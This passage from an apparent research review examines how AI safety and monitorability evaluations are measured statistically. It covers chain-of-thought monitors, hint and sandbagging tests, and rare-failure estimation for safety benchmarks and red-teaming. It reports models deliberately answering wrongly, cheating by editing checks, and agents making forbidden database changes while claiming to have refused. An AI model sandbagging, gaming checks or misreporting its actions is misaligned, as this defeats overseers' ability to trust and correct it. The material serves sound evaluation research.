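Reflection had this difficulty when it compared Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size. It compared responses of similar length, because longer reasoning is often easier to monitor. In one test, a planted answer came with a claim that an authority endorsed it. Beam scored about 0.90, and GLM scored 0.5 to 0.6. The gap is large, but each model's score covers only the questions on which that model reliably followed the planted answer.

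In the sandbagging test, a monitor detected Beam's deliberate wrong answers with high accuracy. GLM gave wrong answers on purpose too rarely to receive a score. A chart of monitorability would show a good result for Beam and a blank for GLM, although GLM's behaviour was arguably better.

### Tests that look for a known solution

Some of OpenAI's tests benefit from high model accuracy. They use problems that have only a few possible solutions, or whose solutions all include certain steps, and the monitor checks whether the reasoning contains one of those solutions or steps.

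A simple example is a number sequence in which each even number is halved and each odd number is tripled and increased by one. If a model correctly answers that it takes 15 steps to get from 22 to 1, its reasoning should contain 11, 34, 17 and so on.

These tests use only right answers, on the assumption that a model can't reach one without following a known solution. On 200 problems, a model with 95 percent accuracy would therefore supply 190 informative cases, and one with 20 percent accuracy would supply 40.

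Such tests cannot measure false alarms, however, because an evaluator would need responses in which the model definitely didn't use a known solution. Wrong answers don't qualify, since the model may have tried a known solution and made a mistake. A monitor that always claimed to have found a solution would therefore get a perfect score.

The assumption behind the tests may also become less reliable as models improve. If a model finds a valid solution that the experts didn't list, the monitor won't match it to a listed one, and the model will appear less monitorable than it is. A model may also remember the answer to a well-known problem. Experts have to write out the solutions by hand for tests drawn from GPQA or AIME, which is expensive. Evaluators can avoid this expense by generating problems automatically, as with the number sequence.

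### Impossible tasks that capable models can do

Stronger models can also undermine tests for cheating. One of OpenAI's coding tests sets requirements that are meant to be impossible, such as a very short program or running time. A model whose program passes all the checks is assumed to have cheated, for example by editing the checks, and the monitor is supposed to notice the cheating.

The requirements come from scaling down the length or running time of a reference solution, and that solution may be far from the best possible. For one problem, the reference solution was 1,317 characters long and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93 characters.

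The outside researchers rebuilt the test and read every run in which this model passed all the checks. In the version that limited running time and warned against cheating, 14 of 125 runs passed, and all 14 contained genuine solutions. The test would have counted each as cheating, so a monitor that correctly reported an honest solution would have lost marks. In the two versions that limited program length, the monitor's score rose by about 17 points when the researchers counted only clear cases of cheating.

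### Scores on easier and harder tests

The surviving questions show where a hint test can be used, but not whether reasoning is easier to monitor on easy or hard problems. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* addresses this with two small models, of 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The researchers used simple hints like Anthropic's, all pointing to wrong answers.

Monitorability fell as puzzles went from small to medium to large in ZebraLogic, a set of logic problems that take more computation as they get larger. It was also consistently lower on GPQA than on the easier university-level science questions from MMLU.

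The researchers suggest that a model can work out easier questions in its reasoning, but may rely on the hint for harder ones without making this clear. That fits Anthropic's finding that models disclosed simple hints less often on GPQA than on MMLU.

Noise could also have contributed to the trend. The researchers collected four responses per question with the hint and scored every question on which the hinted answer was more common with the hint than without it. Suppose a hint has no effect, and the evaluator compares four responses with the hint to four without. If the model guesses among four options, the hinted answer will still be more common with the hint on about 34 percent of questions. If the model gives that answer only 2 percent of the time, the figure is about 7 percent. A monitor that correctly finds no influence on these questions scores zero on them.

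The harder tests therefore probably included more questions that passed the filter by chance. They may also have included more questions on which the hint really worked, so we can't tell how much of the drop in monitorability was due to noise. A stricter filter with separate responses for scoring, like Reflection's, would reduce this problem.

The same concern applies to the paper's finding that monitorability was usually higher when a model's word choices were less random. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the correlation between monitorability and randomness was about −0.82 for the smaller model. The researchers take this as a sign that training narrows a model's reasoning to patterns that are easier to follow. But if less random wording goes with more consistent answers, fewer questions would pass the filter by chance, and the score could rise even if the reasoning became no clearer.

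The difficulty of the training problems also affected how easy the models' reasoning was to monitor. The researchers tested this by training copies of the smaller model on mathematics problems of different difficulty.

| Training problems | Right answers in 16 attempts | Average monitorability | On mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 to 16 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Medium | A mixture | 0.36 | 0.41 |
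| Hard | 1 to 8 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The researchers think the model found too few right answers to the hard problems to learn much from them. This fits its lower accuracy after that training.

Neither model reliably became easier to monitor as its performance improved. During training, the smaller model's monitorability on mathematics rose with its accuracy, while the larger model's monitorability fell. Accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring monitorability, even on the same questions.

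### Legibility and coverage

Google DeepMind's approach needs no hints. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025), a judge model scores each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person could follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the model's answer.

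The researchers chose hard tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and AIME, because models are more likely to need written reasoning on them. They scored only responses with right answers, so that confused reasoning on questions beyond a model's ability wouldn't lower its score. This partly defeats the purpose of using hard tests, since the questions a model gets right are likely to be the easiest for it.

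The table shows the results as percentages of the maximum score, from two different judges.

| Model | Legibility (Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge) | Coverage (same judge) | Legibility (Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge) | Coverage (same judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 96.2% |
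| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% | 93.6% | 94.0% |

These scores are near their own ceiling even though the questions are hard, so a secondary property can saturate independently of accuracy. If each imperfect response lost one point out of four, Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage score would mean that about one response in 40 was imperfect. Comparing two such models would again depend on a few informative cases.

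The choice of judge also matters more near the ceiling. Changing the judge lowered Qwen3's legibility score by 3.7 points, more than the 2.6-point gap between the best and worst models under the first judge. Emmons and colleagues see no substantial difference between the two sets of scores. That conclusion is reasonable for checking that reasoning is broadly readable, but not for ranking the models.

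When the researchers encoded the reasoning or rewrote it in an invented language, legibility fell to between 0 and 50 percent. Removing important steps lowered coverage. These drops show that the judge doesn't give everything full marks, so the measures could serve their intended purpose of warning developers if a change in training or design makes reasoning much harder to read.

Emmons and colleagues' measures would miss many of the omissions that hint tests look for. A model that adopted a professor's correct answer and then wrote a complete argument for it could get full marks for coverage without mentioning the professor. The researchers say that their measures don't test faithfulness, and that developers still need separate tests of models that try to evade monitoring.

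### When the task is too hard for the monitor

Harder questions can supply more informative cases, but they may also be too difficult for the monitor. A low score could then mean that the monitor failed to understand adequate reasoning. This is one reason Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue, in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, that evidence for faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa.

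Three models, the smallest with 14 billion parameters, looked for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect.

For the 14B model, the jury matched the human label on 42 percent of 59 analyses. Always answering "correct" would have matched on 53 percent. The difference is about six cases, so the jury may not be worse than that rule, but nothing suggests it is better. Across the three models, it recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. When the researchers required it to quote evidence from the code, it instead judged almost none correct.

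The task could be judged from this material, since a second human expert who saw exactly what the jury saw agreed moderately with the original labels (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury's agreement with either person was about 0.15.

In one case, a model claimed that text containing null characters would overflow a block of memory. The jury accepted the claim, but it was wrong because all the functions involved stop reading at the first null character. The explanation was coherent, and the jury apparently lacked the expertise to see the mistake.

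Li and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning reflected what happened inside the 14B model. When they disabled an internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they disabled random signals. This is modest evidence (p = 0.051) that the signal affected the answer, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning was faithful. The jury's failure is the stronger result, because it shows that a monitor can perform badly for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

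A monitor's high score can also be misleading. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave the 14B model questions from MMLU and GPQA with a hint that an expert favoured a wrong option. A monitor correctly sorted 22 responses into 11 that the hint had changed and 11 that it had not. It could have done this from the final answers alone, because every changed response gave the hinted answer and every unchanged one gave the right answer.

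The monitor's ability probably matters less in hint tests than in the security task, because noticing that a response mentions a professor takes little knowledge of physics or chemistry. Checking whether an unfamiliar proof on AIME or GPQA matches a known solution is much harder. The same monitor could therefore be reliable on one of OpenAI's tests and unreliable on another that uses the same questions.

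Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to make better monitors. But they point out that evaluators can no longer use agreement with human labels to measure how good a monitor is once it may be better than human experts. They would need another way to establish the truth, such as running the reported attack to see if it works.

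## Safety tests that find no failures

When models behave well, tests for misbehaviour produce few failures to study, and a safety benchmark may produce none. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, consists of 520 harmful requests. If a model produces no harmful output on any of them, its observed failure rate is zero, but the evaluator can still work out how high the true failure rate might be.

### The rule of three

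Suppose each response has the same independent chance *p* of being harmful. The chance of seeing no harmful output in *n* responses is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 prompts it gives 0.58 percent, or about 1 in 173. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. (The Wilson interval for the same result ends a little higher, at 0.73 percent, because it divides the 5 percent between two ends.)

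At a rate of 0.58 percent, a million uses with similar requests would produce about 5,800 harmful outputs. The clean result is also compatible with no harmful outputs at all. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need three million clean responses.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) shows how easily a test can miss failures that have a known chance of occurring. Mao made a software tool fail at eight set rates, from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000, while three small models used it. At the three lowest rates, 1 in 1,000 and below, no failures occurred in any of the 90 test runs.

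Like the intervals discussed earlier, this bound is too optimistic when cases come in clusters, and benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.1 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

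The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose 5 percent of real requests disguise a harmful aim as role-play, which the benchmark doesn't include, and the model complies with a fifth of them. A million requests would then produce 10,000 harmful outputs, more than the bound of 5,800 calculated from the test. The bound can also be too high. If only 1,000 of the million requests resemble the benchmark and the rest are harmless, the bound should be about six harmful outputs.

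Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests, so they clearly don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

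### What a clean result is worth as evidence

Kaur's analysis, from July 2026, also measures how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. It uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. If the true failure rate is either *p<sub>u</sub>* or a lower rate *p<sub>s</sub>*, the ratio for no failures in *n* independent responses is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

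A ratio of 1 means that the result is equally probable under both hypotheses and so provides no evidence for either. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would get through 520 prompts without a failure 59 percent of the time, and a model with half that failure rate would do so 77 percent of the time. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.77. An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to 44 percent.

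Strength of evidence is often measured in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The clean result provides log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.77), or about 0.4 bits.

One harmful output among the 520 would provide more evidence than none. A failure is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it doubles the odds of that rate, and the 519 clean responses then multiply them by 0.77. The combined likelihood ratio is 1.54, or about 0.6 bits, which raises the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 61 percent. When failures are rarer still, clean responses barely change the odds, so a test with no failures provides almost no evidence, while a single failure provides nearly one bit.

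| Failure rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or half that | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 1 in 200 or half that | 1.88 bits for the lower rate | 0.88 bits for the lower rate |
| 1 in 1,000 or half that | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
| 1 in 10,000 or half that | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

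Finding no failures and finding one failure are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 1 in 750. Kaur correctly points out that above this rate, finding none is the stronger evidence. But above about 1 in 375, both results suggest that the model is safer. A model that fails 1 time in 100 should produce about five failures in 520 responses, so finding only one is a reason to think the model is safer than that.

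A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, which a test with no failures can't rule out.

The largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 would still complete it without a failure 12 percent of the time. Red-teaming, in which testers adapt their attack to the model's responses, can provide far more evidence per attempt. Suppose a red-teaming campaign has a 90 percent chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10 percent chance against a safe one. If the campaign fails, it provides 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is safe. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate with the same strength of evidence would take about 4,400 prompts answered without a failure. If the campaign had an 85 percent chance of succeeding against a safe model, its failure would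 provide only 0.6 bits.

These percentages are invented for illustration, and real ones are hard to find. To measure the chance of success against an unsafe model, developers need a reference model they know is unsafe. Kaur notes that they often build such models but almost never publish the result. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a failed campaign would also be less informative than the formula implies. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the responses before it.

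### Sampling the same prompt many times

Many benchmarks collect one response per prompt, although a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (April 2026), Broadwater studied what such benchmarks miss by testing GPT-4o and three smaller open-weight models on about 225 prompts, five from each risk category in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024.

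Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, the setting that makes its responses least random. In 81.7 percent of prompt-model pairs, none of the three responses failed. Broadwater then collected 100 responses per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at a temperature of 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

Three clean responses are weak evidence that a prompt rarely causes failures. The approximation 3/*n* is inaccurate for such a small sample, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63 percent on the failure rate. A prompt that causes a failure one time in five would still produce three clean responses about half the time. After 100 clean responses, the upper bound is 3 percent.

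Sampling more responses per prompt revealed failures on prompts that had seemed safe, and on some prompts the models switched between refusing and complying under the same settings. Estimates for most prompts settled after about 20 to 50 responses. Models with similar scores on the three-response test differed in failure rate by up to a factor of two on the longer test, and their ranking changed. Some of this change in ranking may come from the scoring, since the short test graded prompts on a three-level scale and the longer one counted failed responses.

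Broadwater concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates the risk of failure. It does underestimate how many prompts can ever produce a failure, because the number of prompts observed to fail can only grow with more responses. But it shouldn't bias the average failure rate, provided the responses are independent. If a prompt fails 1 percent of the time, about 97 percent of three-response tests will show no failures and nearly all the others will show a 33 percent failure rate, so the average over many tests is still 1 percent. Three responses are too few to estimate the failure rate of a single prompt, but the average over hundreds of prompts is much more reliable.

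Agents, models that act through software tools, can also fail intermittently. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on 20 tasks in a simulated business system, usually 8 to 32 times per task. After each run, a program checked the database for unauthorised changes that nobody could properly undo. No model caused damage on every run of any task. In the main development group, 13 model-task pairs caused damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these pairs would have caused no damage 80 percent of the time.

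Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, eight runs would all be free of damage about a quarter of the time. Checking the database also caught failures that reading the transcript would have missed, because one family of models made a forbidden change while saying it had refused.

### Zeros in developers' documents

Readers can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate only if the developer reports how many trials it ran. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) includes an October 2026 audit of eight developers' documents from January 2025 to August 2026. Singh searched the documents for zero or near-zero results and selected one claim per developer.

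| Developer and model | Reported result | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | No successes on a task involving AlphaFold | 10 attempts at one task |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No reverse-engineering challenges solved | 4 challenges, 30 attempts each |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No Hack the Box (hacking) challenges solved | 13 challenges, 5 to 30 attempts each |
| Microsoft, Phi-4-Mini | 0% defect rate on self-harm | Not given |
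| Amazon, Nova Premier | Within the safety threshold | Not given |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Below professional capability | Not given |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No plausible catastrophic risk enabled | Not given |
| Mistral | No suitable document found | – |

The top three results come from tests of potentially dangerous abilities, where solving the task is the worrying outcome. OpenAI's model failed all ten attempts, which puts an upper bound of 26 percent on its success rate at that one task. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind results are harder to convert into a bound because a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, and Singh warns against treating either the challenges or the attempts as independent trials.

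Without a denominator, readers can't even tell whether a zero is exact. Four failures in 1,000 responses would also round to 0 percent.

Singh selected the earliest suitable document from each developer, so the audit doesn't show how common such omissions are. A developer may also give the missing number elsewhere. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents also found few exact counts, with only one result giving them for both harmful outcomes and trials.

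Even exact counts can leave out the rate that matters to users. Kaur cites the report on Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful response. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but counted only the prompts, so readers can't work out what share of responses were harmful.

### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

Researchers can sometimes estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures. A model that refuses a prompt in testing may still have a small chance of giving a harmful answer to it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance for each test prompt, usually by computing the probability that the model would write a particular harmful sentence. They then use the ten most failure-prone prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to cause a failure.

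The method converts each prompt's probability of failure, *p*, into a score *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If one prompt in *n* scores above *ψ<sub>n</sub>*, then

$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger values of *n*. They assume that those scores already follow the line and that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Attackers who change their tactics would violate the second assumption.

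The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

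The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72 percent figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

### Making failures more common

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for the increase. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) does this by adjusting a copy of the model so that it fails more often. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful response, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Adding up these weighted failures and dividing by the total number of samples gives an estimate of the original model's failure rate.

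The copy has to cover all the main ways the original can fail, because the estimate will usually miss any kind of failure the copy rarely produces. Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events that were easy to check, such as whether certain tokens appeared in the text. The events' probabilities had been estimated independently, and some were as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, 95 percent of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the reference value. Once the copy was ready, each estimate needed only 128 samples.

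*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful responses, by steering the model's internal activity. According to Yang and colleagues, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing at failure rates near 1 in 10,000, but it relied on examples of the harmful behaviour.

An estimate is harder to trust when there is no independent way to check it. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrote parts of a small model's children's stories, favouring changes that made them unusually hard or easy to read, and then corrected for this bias. This gave them estimates for extremes that never appeared in 4.2 million ordinary samples, but they found that longer runs might change the estimates substantially. When Yang and colleagues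 tried the approach on events of known probability, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can be broken down into five stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10. If *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F<sub>L</sub>* are increasingly narrow sets of cases and *F<sub>L</sub>* contains only the failures, then

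$$P(F_L)=P(F_1)\prod_{l=2}^{L}P(F_l\mid F_{l-1})$$

The evaluator scores a sample of cases by how close they are to failure, keeps the top tenth, and replaces the rest with new cases that score at least as high. The evaluator repeats this until the sample reaches the failures. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate that five rounds of 20,000 samples would be enough for a 1-in-100,000 event. Direct testing would take about 10 million samples to get within 10 percent of the true rate.

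The method needs a score that rises as cases get closer to failure, which is hard to define for text. Wang and colleagues base theirs on labelled examples of normal and harmful conversations and on the internal activity of Llama Guard, a model that detects unsafe content. A high score doesn't always mean a failure, so they estimate the chance of failure by multiplying the estimated chance of a high score by precision (the share of high-scoring cases that are failures) and dividing by recall (the share of failures that score highly).

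One test of the method used simulated populations of users that included some attackers. When at least 1 user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 percent on average. However, the reference values had a margin of error of about 28 percent, so the test can't show that the method is accurate to 2.6 percent. Measuring recall also requires known failures from the same mix of users, which an evaluator whose benchmark found no failures doesn't have.

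### Scoring an estimate of zero

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated in stages how often a particular token is a model's top prediction on random text. The models had only one, two or four layers, and the probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The method assumes that a simple statistical distribution describes the model's internal activity, including its extremes. Some estimates were far too low where the distribution fitted poorly.

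Some competing methods often found no text that led to the rarest tokens, so they estimated the probability of those tokens as zero. An evaluator who divides the number of failures by the number of prompts also gets zero when a benchmark finds no failures. The Itakura–Saito loss, a standard measure of error, is infinite for an estimate of zero. Earlier researchers avoided infinite losses by adjusting the estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment relied on the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

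Parulekar and Liu's alternative scores an estimate *q̂* of a true probability *q* as

$$B(q,\hat q)=\int_q^{\hat q}\frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant *ε* keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and *α* controls how much larger the penalty is for an underestimate than for an overestimate. At *α* = 1.5, the two penalties are about equal. At *α* = 2, with a negligible *ε*, the penalty for an estimate ten times too low is nearly five times the penalty for one ten times too high.

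The choice of *α* changed which method performed best. The staged method matched or beat its strongest competitor, an older method that tends to overestimate, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, but the older method did better when underestimates were penalized more heavily. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

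The true probabilities in this comparison were themselves estimated from about 4.3 billion random texts. That sample is large enough for most of the range, but a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times on average.

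## How to design a test with enough informative cases

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model hedges when it is wrong. The test has to produce enough wrong answers, so the evaluator should first decide how many are needed and then work out how many questions to ask. The procedure proposed here uses standard statistics. Researchers have tested several of its steps separately, but not the procedure as a whole.

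### How many errors to collect

The evaluator first decides what counts as a hedge and how precise the result has to be. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives the usual formula for the number of cases *n* needed to estimate a share *p* to within a margin *ε*:

$$n=\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

*z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. In the guide's example, a share of about 80 percent requires 246 cases for a margin of 5 points. An evaluator who cannot estimate the hedging rate should assume 50 percent, which gives the largest result, 385 cases.

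Each case in this test is a wrong answer, so dividing by the error rate gives the number of questions.

| Accuracy | Questions for 97 errors (margin of 10 points) | Questions for 385 errors (margin of 5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 240 | 960 |
| 90% | 970 | 3,850 |
| 98% | 4,850 | 19,250 |
| 99.5% | 19,400 | 77,000 |

When comparing two models, the number of errors an evaluator needs depends mostly on the size of the difference to be detected. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between hedging rates of 60 and 80 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, the evaluator needs about 80 errors from each model. For rates of 60 and 70 percent, the evaluator needs about 350. At 98 percent accuracy, each model must answer about 4,000 questions in the first case and 17,500 in the second. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026)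 advises researchers to do this calculation in advance, starting from the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) studied a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers in which it has little confidence. Before running their main test, they decided that a useful result would need at least 100 wrong answers. On the first set of questions, BIRD, the model had got 27 percent of answers wrong, so 370 answers would have been enough. On the second, Spider, the model was right 92.6 percent of the time, and only 73 of the 983 graded answers were wrong. The system withheld 35.6 percent of those 73 (95 percent Wilson interval, 26 to 47 percent). Reaching 100 wrong answers would have taken about 1,350 graded answers. Venkat and Anjali report the shortfall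 openly, which is the main benefit of having set a minimum.

The evaluator also has to measure how often the model hedges on right answers, because a model that hedges on everything would hedge on all its errors. Right answers are plentiful when a model is almost always right, and a random sample of 385 is enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

A larger sample won't correct for a poor judge. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, a second judge changed the hedging rate for Anthropic's models by 13 points, so people should also label a sample of the answers.

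### Stopping after a set number of errors

The question counts in the table assume that the evaluator knows the error rate. If the evaluator expects 98 percent accuracy and the model turns out to be 98.5 percent accurate, 19,250 questions will produce about 290 errors instead of 385.

The alternative is to ask questions in random order until the model has made a set number of errors, a method that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane described in 1945. At 98 percent accuracy, reaching 385 errors takes 19,250 questions on average, and between about 17,300 and 21,200 in 95 percent of tests.

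If the model makes its *r*th error on question *N*, the unbiased estimate of its error rate is

$$\hat e=\frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

Dividing *r* by *N* would slightly overstate the error rate, because the test always ends on an error. The standard error is about the estimate divided by √*r*. With 100 errors, the standard error is about a tenth of the error rate, whether that rate is 2 percent or 0.2 percent.

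This stopping rule doesn't bias the hedging rate, because it depends on how many errors the model makes, not on whether it hedges on them. Stopping when the hedging rate looked good would bias it. The evaluator should also set a maximum number of questions in advance and, if the test reaches it, report the errors found with the wider interval that results from having fewer of them. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, collecting 385 errors would take nearly four million questions, so the methods for estimating rare failures become more practical.

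### Errors that share a source

These counts assume the errors are independent. An evaluator can collect errors faster by generating many questions from one template, but each error then adds less information.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the loss on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics problems into templates with many variants each. The standard deviation of the score across repeated tests was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95 percent intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the model's score on the full pool in only 51 percent of the tests with ten templates.

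The correction used earlier for clustered safety prompts, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, can also help with planning. In Qiu's data, the correlation *ρ* between results from the same source was about 0.74 for mathematics templates, but only 0.034 for programming tasks from the same code repository. With five errors per source, 385 errors would count as about 97 independent ones at the first correlation and about 340 at the second. These correlations are for accuracy, and hedging could cluster more or less, so the evaluator needs a small pilot test to measure the correlation for hedging.

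Qiu tested how well a pilot predicts the loss. From results on 15 original questions and their variants, Qiu predicted that using ten templates would multiply the standard deviation on other questions by 3.49, and the measured figure was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and single predictions were off by up to 16 percent. The prediction was this close only when the calculation allowed for drawing problems from a limited pool, while the simple correction gave 2.77.

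The pilot should share no sources with the main test. Qiu first split the templates but not the original questions behind them, so 28 to 37 original questions ended up on both sides of the split. Repeating the analysis with a proper split changed the results only slightly, but an evaluator can't know beforehand that the change will be small.

### Where to find more errors

If 19,000 questions are too many, the evaluator needs questions that the model gets wrong more often. Some task families have adjustable difficulty, such as logic puzzles of increasing size, sums with more numbers, or LifeEval with its narrowing age ranges. A program can often generate both the questions and the answers. At a level where the model is 60 percent accurate, 960 questions supply the 385 errors. But each family covers only one kind of work, and a model that hedges after a slip in a long sum might not hedge after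 misremembering a date. As difficulty rises, the errors may also change from occasional slips to failures on problems the model has no idea how to solve.

The evaluator can instead choose, for each model, questions that it gets right about 60 percent of the time. This takes repeated attempts at each question, which is how *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's accuracy on a single question. Estimating it to within 10 points takes about 97 attempts. Ten attempts are enough for a rough sort, but a model that gets a question right 95 percent of the time will still get it right in all ten attempts about 60 percent of the time. The main weakness is that each model answers different questions, as in the monitorability tests. Choosing questions that models get wrong also tends to pick out questions with wrong answer keys, as it did in the test sets built from ImageNet.

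New questions reduce the risk that the model has memorised the answers, and the evaluator can have people check each answer before the test begins. But new questions are expensive and may be as easy as the old ones.

The check must cover the grading method as well as the answers. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked models to judge whether code for computer chips was correct. The test began with 120 pairs of correct and faulty versions, and a simulation had confirmed every label. On inspection, six of the "faulty" versions worked exactly like the correct ones and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs, 5 percent of the total, accounted for half of the faults the models had apparently missed.

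The grader's strictness also affects how many errors a test yields. When Venkat and Anjali regraded their BIRD answers with a rebuilt, more lenient grader, the number of wrong answers fell from 410 to about 250.

### Planted errors and natural ones

An evaluator can create as many informative cases as they want by planting errors. In a hedging test, the evaluator could change one step of a model's answer, present the result to the model as its own work and see whether the model expresses doubt. But a model may detect planted errors more or less easily than its own.

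In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared planted errors with natural ones. Small monitor models read the reasoning of larger models and judged whether it contained a mistake. For the planted errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted one mistake into correct reasoning and carried it through to a wrong final answer. The natural errors came from problems that most of the larger models had got wrong.

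The study scores monitors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that really are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong cases that the monitor flags, also called sensitivity):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

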